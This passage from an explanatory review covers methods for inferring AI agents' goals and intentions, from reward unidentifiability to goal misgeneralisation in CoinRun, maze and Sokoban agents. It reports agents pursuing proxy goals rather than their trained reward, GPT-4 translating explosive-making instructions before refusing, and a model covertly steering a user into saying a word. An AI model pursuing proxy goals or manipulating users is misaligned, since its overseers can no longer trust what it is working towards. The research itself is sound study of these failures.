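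Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the cheese-hating mouse, though most people would call it far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning a pair into its mirror image takes only two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length. The pair with no wants, a planner that always produces π and a reward of 0, is among the simplest of all. It is hardly more complicated than π itself, and no fitting pair can be much simpler than π, because a program that describes a fitting pair can also produce π by applying the planner to the reward.

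This argument assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short, since someone could invent a language that describes the cheese-loving mouse with a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider correct for a human is much more complicated than the three above. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it changes the price they will pay for wine less. The conjecture is less plausible for simple agents. "Wants cheese and takes the shortest route" is about as short as any description that generates the mouse's moves, so simplicity doesn't count against it, though it doesn't favour it over the mirror image either.

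All of these pairs predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them matters only to someone who wants to do more than predict the agent as it is now. For example, an assistant acting on the mouse's behalf would remove the cheese if it believed the mouse hated cheese. If the assistant can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its shortfall in reward will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function. People nevertheless agree fairly often about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they cannot have learned from observation alone.

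### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Suppose the observer simply assumes that the agent plans perfectly. Many reward functions still fit, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which ones. To build another reward function R₂ with the same best actions, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, then set the rewards so that

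E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s)

for every action a that was already optimal in state s, and so that the left-hand side is smaller for every other action. Here s′ is the next state. Even unlimited observation of an optimal agent cannot narrow the reward down further than this family. For example, a mouse that always takes cheese worth 1 may value the crumb it leaves behind at 0.9 or at 0.

An observer can learn more about an agent's reward function if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. A common model of such an agent makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 5 and cheese worth 1, the mouse chooses the cheese about 62% of the time if the crumb is worth 0.9, and about 99% of the time if it is worth 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such an agent determines the reward function except for two kinds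 of change. One is adding a difference of potentials, which Abel and Ho used to explain how two rewards can have the same meaning, and the other is moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. But the observer must know β, because doubling every reward and halving β does not change the mouse's choices.

Moving reward from one result to another can leave predictions unchanged in one environment but make them wrong in another. Suppose that pulling a lever releases cheese half the time, and that the mouse could take a crumb worth 0.4 instead. One reward function gives 1 if the cheese appears and 0 if it doesn't, and a second does the reverse. Both make the lever worth 0.5, so both correctly predict that the mouse will pull it. In another house, the lever works nine times out of ten. The lever is now worth 0.9 under the first function and 0.1 under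 the second, so the second wrongly predicts that the mouse will take the crumb.

Skalse and colleagues show that this can happen whenever the new environment changes the probabilities of the states an action can lead to. A reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can assign such an action any expected reward in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If they depend only on the present state and action, this particular ambiguity disappears. Watching the mouse in both houses would also reduce it, but would not help distinguish a cheese-lover from a cheese-hater.

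### Measuring how close an agent comes to a goal

Cano Córdoba and colleagues avoid searching through all possible goals by starting with an event that has already happened, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. They treat the event as a goal set G and ask how close the agent came to doing everything it could to reach G. From a state s, let P(s) be the probability that the agent reaches G. Let P_max(s) and P_min(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a comparison group could achieve. Then

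scope of agency: σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

intention-quotient: ρ(s) = [P(s) − P_min(s)] / [P_max(s) − P_min(s)].

If the best policy for hitting the pedestrian succeeds with probability 0.9, the worst with 0.1 and the car's own policy with 0.7, the scope of agency is 0.8 and the intention-quotient is 0.75. For a sequence of states, the scope is the average of the individual scopes. The intention-quotient is also an average, but each state is weighted by its scope, so states where the car had little influence over the outcome count less.

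An agent that intends an outcome may still have a quotient below 1. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives three possible reasons: the agent's training stopped early, it was balancing several goals, or it learned in an environment slightly different from the one the investigators use. The test therefore uses thresholds. In the traffic study, when the scope was at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. All other results were inconclusive.

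The study simulated a car on an icy road that hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk after a parked truck had hidden the pedestrian from view. The car could brake, accelerate or coast, at speeds of up to 5 metres per second. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded from the comparison any policy that stopped the car when no pedestrian was within 15 metres, because otherwise a car that never moved would have been the benchmark for safety. In the original sequence of events, the intention-quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, which meant the car had too little influence over the outcome for its behaviour to be good evidence of its intentions.

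Investigators can look for more evidence in counterfactual scenarios, which resemble the original events but differ in some relevant detail. An expert can propose them, or a program can generate them by varying features that the expert has marked as important. Here the program varied where the road was slippery, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. It added five scenarios at a time until the result was conclusive or the total reached a limit. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compared three driving policies in this way, with these results:

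| Driving policy | Scenarios, including the original | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intentional behaviour |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | inconclusive |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

In the original events, the three policies had been almost impossible to tell apart.

The numbers do not show that policy 1 was aiming at the pedestrian. A car that ignores pedestrians and is designed only to arrive quickly could also come close to the highest possible chance of a collision. The law treats these cases differently. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) distinguishes direct intent, which covers what a person aims at and the means to it, from oblique intent, which covers side effects the person knows are virtually certain. Someone who bombs an aircraft to collect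 the insurance does not aim to kill the passengers, but obliquely intends their deaths. Knowingly taking an unreasonable risk is recklessness, which is less serious than either form of intent.

These legal categories depend on what the accused foresaw. Ashton notes that experts can inspect an algorithm in a way that judges can't inspect a defendant's mind, but that some algorithms trained by reward never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues have no access to the agent's beliefs, so they claim only to find evidence of intention. Their method also needs an accurate model of the environment and a policy that investigators can run in it.

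### What the test makes of the rescuers

The intention-quotient gives odd results for the rescuers who don't know which shaft the ten miners are in and so block neither. If the two shafts are equally likely, the formula gives:

| Goal set | P | P_max | P_min | Intention-quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten survive | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody survives | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| At least nine survive | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
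| The lowest miner drowns | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

The scope of agency is ½ in every row, just enough to draw a conclusion under the traffic study's thresholds. The quotient of 0 for "nobody survives" is reassuring. The 0 for "all ten survive" would count as evidence that the rescuers were not trying to save everyone. That is true in a narrow sense, since they chose the one action certain to lose a miner, but they still cared about the tenth miner. If they learned that the miners were in shaft A, they would block it, and their quotient for "all ten survive" would rise from 0 to 1 without any change in what they value.

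The goal "at least nine survive" gives an informed rescuer no reason to save the tenth miner, even though it scores 1 whether or not the rescuers know the location and so looks like the stable goal behind both choices. The last row is a more serious problem, because it would count as evidence that the rescuers were trying to drown someone. An agent that hedges accepts a certain small loss to avoid a possible large one, and the intention-quotient cannot distinguish a loss that an agent accepts from one that it seeks.

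Counterfactual scenarios help if they change what the agent knows. When the rescuers know that the miners are in shaft A, they block it, and the quotient for "the lowest miner drowns" falls to 0. Cano Córdoba and colleagues take a plain average over scenarios, so one scenario where the rescuers lack this knowledge and one where they have it give ½, which is inconclusive. The test no longer suggests that the rescuers intended the drowning, but "all ten survive" also averages ½, so the test still does not identify what they wanted. Averaging discards the informative fact that the rescuers changed their action exactly when their information changed. The same loss could occur in the traffic study, because removing the truck changed what the car could see.

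### Whether the agent would have acted differently

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a different test to separate aims from side effects. In its example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. In general, an agent intended an outcome if some other action, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome, would have been just as good for the agent as the one it took.

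This gives much better answers about the rescuers, if we assume that they count survivors. Suppose they learn that the lowest miner will drown whatever they do. Leaving both shafts open still saves nine, while blocking one saves an average of 4.5, so they would make the same choice, which means they did not intend the drowning. Now suppose that another crew is certain to rescue the nine higher miners. Leaving both shafts open still saves nine, but blocking one gives the lowest miner an even chance of survival and saves an average of 9.5. The rescuers would now block a shaft, which means they had intended to save the nine. An observer could run both checks without knowing the rescuers' utility function.

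An agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient by itself. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants to look good to her friends and gets a tax deduction, and with only one of these benefits she would keep the money. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes which, if guaranteed together, would make an alternative policy just as good. Writing π for the agent's policy, π̂ for the alternative, U for total utility and Y for the set of outcomes, the condition is

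E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π].

No smaller set may satisfy this condition. Otherwise Alice would also count as intending to receive the charity's newsletter, which she gets as a result of donating.

The definition restricts the circumstances in the same way, to exclude lucky accidents. For example, a spy may send signals that lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If one submarine misses the signal and wanders in by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause it to enter. The definition implies that an agent cannot intentionally cause something it believes it can't affect.

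The definition evaluates everything according to the agent's beliefs about the world. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car out of nervousness and kills a pedestrian who, unknown to him, is his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

Observers cannot directly inspect how a trained system represents the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The observer guarantees an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with the agent's own intention under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility after every possible change to the environment. It must also prefer its original policy to the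 alternative only when the original gives strictly higher utility. Without the optimality condition, an agent that switched policies because any change confused it would seem to intend whatever the observer had guaranteed. The condition on ties is needed because a mouse that kept walking out of habit after being handed the cheese would otherwise seem not to have intended to get it.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, no longer headed for the end of the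 level when a coin was directly in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin. A complete test would have to check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible.

The researchers also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, by changing its prompt and judging whether the meaning of its answer changed. In one prompt, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that the model intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

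In another demonstration, the model was instructed to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user had mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. When it was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys and moved on once the user had said the word. The test therefore also detects intermediate goals.

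Another case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it behaved differently when the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Alternatively, it may have recognised them from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm because of the added sentence.

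The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. An experimenter could separate the two effects by naming C-4 while saying that the user does not know how to make it. If the model still refused, the guarantee would not explain the change. The heart attack case needs a similar control, because an ambulance on its way also changes what the patient should do in the meantime. Guaranteeing an outcome for a language model usually means adding words to the prompt, and those words may affect its answer for other reasons. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough to be roughly optimal, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far their assumptions hold for language models.

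### Goal-directedness as success in prediction

Both of these tests are about particular outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much it helps an observer predict an agent to assume that the agent is pursuing a given utility function. An agent could pursue it well or badly, so for each level of expected utility that the agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, because this adds the fewest further assumptions. They measure randomness by entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that Araya-López and colleagues used to reward an agent for what it knows. They then choose the level whose policy best predicts the agent, and calculate how much better it predicts than random guessing.

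For the one-step mouse, with a utility of 1 for cheese and −1 for none, these policies choose each direction with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). If p_β is the probability that such a policy gives to the mouse's actual move, the score is

max over β of E[ln p_β − ln ½].

Setting β = ln 2 best predicts a mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, because the prediction then gives that move the same probability. The average logarithm of the probability predicted for the mouse's move is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

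Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not affect the score, because β adjusts to compensate. A constant utility function scores 0, because it predicts an agent's actions no better than assuming they are random. MacDermott and colleagues can therefore rule out one of the two trivial descriptions that fit every agent, but not the other, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a utility function defined on its own actions, like the twitching creature's. To avoid this, the observer has to exclude the actions and look only at their effects. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so measuring how goal-directed it is towards that text would reveal little.

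The measure can also identify the goal of an agent that hedges, if the observer includes cases where the agent has different information. Suppose the rescuers learn the miners' location half the time, and always choose the action that saves the most miners on average. "Number of survivors" then scores 1.10, the maximum for a choice among three actions. "At least nine survive" scores 0.75, because it cannot predict whether informed rescuers will block the right shaft or leave both open. "All ten survive" scores only about 0.10, because it predicts that rescuers who don't know the location will gamble.

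However, "number of deaths" also scores 1.10, because β can be negative. The measure gives the same score to an agent that perfectly minimises a utility function as to one that perfectly maximises it, which is the same problem as with the cheese-hating mouse. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance. This would favour "survivors" over "number of deaths" by assuming that agents tend to succeed at what they attempt. Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of assumption cannot be derived from observation.

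MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made its actions more random, the score fell towards 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to up to four and measured the best policy for each version. The score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because an agent could more easily reach a larger goal by accident. But when they used a neural network to search for the utility function with the highest score, that score stayed high. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted the policy better than the true reward did.

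A high score also does not distinguish final goals from steps towards them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through some earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later. This helps an observer who can't wait for distant results, but it also means that the observer can't tell from the score alone whether a mouse wants to reach the cheese or only the corridor leading to it.

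### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard direct most of their criticism at this measure. In their no-cheese example, the mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good because none gets it any cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese as well as possible. They raise the same problem for a maze in which every route ends in a black hole. The measure gives a score of 0 in such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then both the highest and the lowest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally directed at the cheese.

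This objection is weaker than it looks, because MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure as the amount of evidence that the chosen variables provide, and an empty maze provides none. A mouse that searches an empty maze may well want cheese and wrongly believe the maze contains some. The observer can find out more by moving the mouse to mazes with cheese. This reply doesn't work for a system that nobody can safely put in the relevant situation.

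Their objection about granularity is more serious. Whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese is one case of a general problem, because another condition can be added to any goal made up of n conditions. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the same victory is consistent with both. The problem affects measurement as well as philosophy. In the cliff experiment, MacDermott and colleagues knew which reward their policy was optimal for, but a narrower goal still scored higher. More observations will distinguish the two goals only if they include situations where the two goals would lead to different actions, such as a grid in which the wind has blown the agent close to a different goal square.

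The measure is also harder to apply when agents respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can each smell the cheese and watch the other, and that move at the same time. If they are competing, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse has to guess which. Each mouse's choice then depends on the other's, and the causal diagrams behind the measure do not allow such loops. Game theory can deal with them, but the observer must first assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

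Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend treating other agents as part of the environment. They argue that, from one agent's point of view, it makes no difference whether the others follow a sophisticated policy or move by chance, as long as the model's probabilities are correct. This is reasonable for a second mouse with fixed habits, but it fails if the second mouse anticipates the first one's strategy. The tests compare what the first mouse did with policies it did not follow, and the second mouse would have responded differently to those policies.

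Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking for goals inside the system would avoid these problems. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For instance, a mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because the experiment used two artificial tasks and examined only the networks' weights, not their activity as they ran.

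### Dennett's reply

Defenders of these measures can answer that goals were never supposed to be hidden objects. To take what Dennett calls the intentional stance is to explain a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. On Rajcic and Søgaard's account, Dennett treats this as one level of explanation among others, useful when a system is too complex to predict from its physics or design. Since he judges an attribution by how well it predicts, two different attributions can both be valid if each predicts well in its own context.

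This resolves the no-cheese case, because attributing a desire for cheese to a mouse that can't get any doesn't help an observer predict what it will do. It also makes granularity less of a problem, since the observer has to choose between "this cheese" and "any cheese" only where their predictions differ. It partly resolves the case of the two mice. Exact calculation may be impossible, but a prediction only has to be good enough, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves cite evidence that people reason no more than two or three levels deep about what others think. An observer could therefore predict human competitors with a fairly shallow model, though artificial agents may not share that limit.

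Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this defence gives up any claim to objective measurement. They are right that the observer chooses the variables, the situations and the standard of comparison. But once those are fixed, everyone who does the calculation gets the same result, such as 0.19 for the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using such measures as practical tools if researchers use them only where appropriate and state their assumptions. For safety testing, they would rather run agents in realistic simulations and watch for patterns such as persistence, without naming a goal in advance.

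The cheese-hating mouse behaves exactly like the cheese-loving one in every maze, so predicting its behaviour cannot reveal which kind it is. The difference is irrelevant to predicting where the mouse will go next, but it matters to someone who wants to help the mouse and must decide whether to put out more cheese. They can decide only by assuming that mice are usually good at getting what they want.

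## Experiments on trained game-playing agents

Inferring an agent's goals from its behavior alone requires an assumption about how it plans. Researchers who train the agent themselves have more evidence, because they know which reward they used, can build new levels in which two possible goals would lead to different moves, and can read and change the numbers inside the network while it runs. Some of the clearest results come from small networks that play simple video games.

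### What reward does during training

It is natural to expect an agent trained by reward to pursue reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, in which a training program uses the reward to adjust the network's weights. In the simplest version, the agent takes action a in state s and goes on to earn a return G, and the program then changes the weights θ as follows:

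θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here α is a small step size, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Suppose a network has one adjustable score for each of two actions, left and right, and chooses them with equal probability. It goes right, and the reward is 10. With α = 0.01, the update raises the probability of going right from 0.5 to about 0.525. The network doesn't need to receive the 10 as an input, and the program can stop calculating rewards once training ends.

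Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot's network is probably processing trash and cans, so the resulting update strengthens the computations that recognise trash and pick it up. It doesn't strengthen computations about the button, because those played no part in the action. If the robot later worked out what the button does, it would not yet have a reason to press it.

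Turner argues that selecting for agents that earn a lot of reward favors those that seek anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as those that seek reward itself. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain square, and that square is the only red object around, then agents that seek reward, the square or red things all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible.

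Turner accepts that an agent could come to seek reward. For example, a person who keeps thinking about how rewarding pizza will be may come to value the reward itself. Some algorithms provably converge on the best policy for their reward, but the proofs assume very thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. One commenter agreed that learned policies probably can't be described purely as optimising anything, but doubted the particular departures from reward that Turner described. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train an agent without giving it a model of its environment to plan with.

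*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which training uses to judge the agent, from the target states that the agent acts to reach. Once training stops, only the target states still guide the agent's behavior. People keep learning all their lives while also acting to reach targets, which may be why the two kinds of goal are easy to confuse.

### Moving the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, the game on which Ward and colleagues later tried their test of intention. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels. The agent started on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward.

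The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. Falling into the first pit would instead have been a failure of ability.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a baseline agent got the moved coin 55.50% of the time, and that the standard trained agent got it only 3.63 percentage points more often. That difference may exist only because the trained agent was better at staying alive.

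Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels. These agents ignored the coin much less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Only a small difference in reward was needed. If an agent that ignores coins still hits about 55% of the misplaced ones, then by a rough calculation it loses just under 1% of its reward when the coin is misplaced in 2% of levels. When the coin is always at the end, the agent loses no reward by ignoring it, so no update can discourage the habit. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce agents that coped with coins anywhere.

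The original 100,000 levels varied in other ways, but all of them had the coin at the end of the level. An agent may not need reward to learn that the coin can be elsewhere. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained with a modified method first explored 50 of the new levels without any reward information, and then got the coin 71.70% of the time.

### "Go right" or "get the coin"

During training, the agent would have earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin, go right or reach the wall. Tests with the coin moved gave evidence against the goal of getting the coin. To distinguish between the other two goals, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

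"Go right and avoid obstacles" is therefore the best of the three descriptions, but it isn't a goal set, because the agent never arrived anywhere that counted as success. A reward of one point for every step to the right fits the behavior better than a goal set does. So does a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles, and the agent's movements do not show which of the two better describes what the network computes.

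The network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which resembles a utility function. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor walked past that point. An actor that maximised the critic's estimates would have stopped there or come back. So finding a value function inside a network does not establish the mechanism claim unless the network also uses that function to choose its actions.

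Agents can also settle on a substitute for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to call this choice a mistake.

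In the other game, the agent collected keys and earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the researchers reversed the ratio for the test. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already owned, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

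### The cheese and the corner

In another of these experiments, the agents learned to find cheese that was always near the top right of a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised, studied one of the resulting networks, which had 3.5 million parameters. During this network's training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

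Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged at some square. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model with just three inputs was right 82.4% of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

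The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when each distance was short. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

A single utility function could explain the effect of the number of steps, since an agent that valued both places and discounted later rewards would often prefer nearby cheese. But such an agent should not care about the straight-line distance to the cheese through the walls, which seemed to make a difference even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. The evidence for this is modest, because removing straight-line distance as an input lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

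The researchers then examined the network's internal calculations. About halfway through, the network produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, the high values followed the cheese around the maze. To check whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers recorded in a different maze. In a test on 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information.

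Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to 5.5 often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better still. The network must therefore also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

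They could also separately influence the agent's tendencies to go to the cheese and to the corner. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the agent was choosing its moves. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there, and doing both at once produced both effects.

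Separate changes inside the network could weaken the agent's tendency to go to one place and strengthen its tendency to go to the other, whereas watching the agent could show only that it sometimes went to each. But the experiment did not clearly find a stored desire for cheese. Subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it did not make the agent more likely to seek the cheese. The edit probably changed the network's information about where the cheese was, much as correcting the map of Levine's delivery drone would change where it flew without changing its goal.

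### Plans inside Sokoban networks

The maze network could conceivably just react to each position as it comes. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, describe model-free agents in general this way, comparing them to people who act on fast, intuitive thinking. They argue that such agents can still act intentionally, since people do many things intentionally out of habit. But a network trained without being given a model of the world may still learn parts of one, as has happened in Sokoban.

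Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing network that updates its memory three times before every move. They suspected that the network stored, for each square of the board, the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, if any.

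They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a particular fact from a network's activity. Probes on the network's memory predicted the later pushes far better than probes on the board itself. The predicted pushes formed routes between boxes and targets. Over successive updates, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network often dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

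A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the stored plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the memory to represent the long route. The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route after they edited the last of the network's three layers.

| Part of the plan changed | Edit based on the probe | Random edit of similar size |
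|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edited plans therefore changed what the agent did over a whole level. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a plan in a similar network that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead and affected behaviour.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network plans. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store planned movements, and most of these stand for a particular direction. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

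The network's weights extend a planned route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase it, so another can replace it. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers used this understanding to improve the network by hand. After they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board.

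The training reward also subtracted 0.1 for every step, so the agent could sensibly be described as trying to solve the puzzle in as few steps as possible. That description predicts its usual behaviour, but the network does not choose between routes by adding up their step penalties. The stored values do not get weaker as a route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

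This is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than anything from CoinRun. The network represents boxes, targets and routes, and uses these representations to choose its moves. Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as having a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. Their account is incomplete because they could not interpret 21 of the network's channels.

### Revising a plan

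An agent playing Sokoban has little reason to make conditional plans, because the whole board is visible and every push has a predictable result. Bush and colleagues nevertheless changed the walls during a game to test whether their agent would revise its plans.

The researchers published five examples in which a new wall blocked the agent's planned route, and the agent found another route in all five. When they instead removed a wall to open a better route, the agent changed its plan in three examples and kept the old one in the other two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. A planner that fully optimised the training reward would have taken the better route every time. These few illustrative examples do not show how often the agent misses an improvement.

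Some of the agent's mistakes come from having too little time to calculate. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent started beside a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor and made the level impossible. With corridors two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels immediately. With corridors 14 squares long, it needed three extra steps of standing still to do as well, because it built its plan backward from the far end and this took longer. The same network avoided the trap when given more time, so an observer who saw only its mistakes might wrongly conclude that its only goal was to fill the nearest target.

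The Sokoban-playing network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level. The extra steps reduced its reward but gave it more computation before it made a push it couldn't undo, and training had encouraged this behavior. The pacing resembles the mouse's walk to the junction, except that the mouse learns something new about the maze, while the Sokoban agent can already see the whole board and only works out what follows from it.

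### Learning from unexpected results

Games with hidden information are a better test of whether an agent changes course because it has learned something. *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. Occasionally the levers swap roles. A simple network that sees no history has to unlearn the old choice slowly, through further training. A network with a memory, trained on its own history of rewards, would pull the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switch abruptly, even though its weights no longer change. The example illustrates how such networks behave and does not come from a particular experiment.

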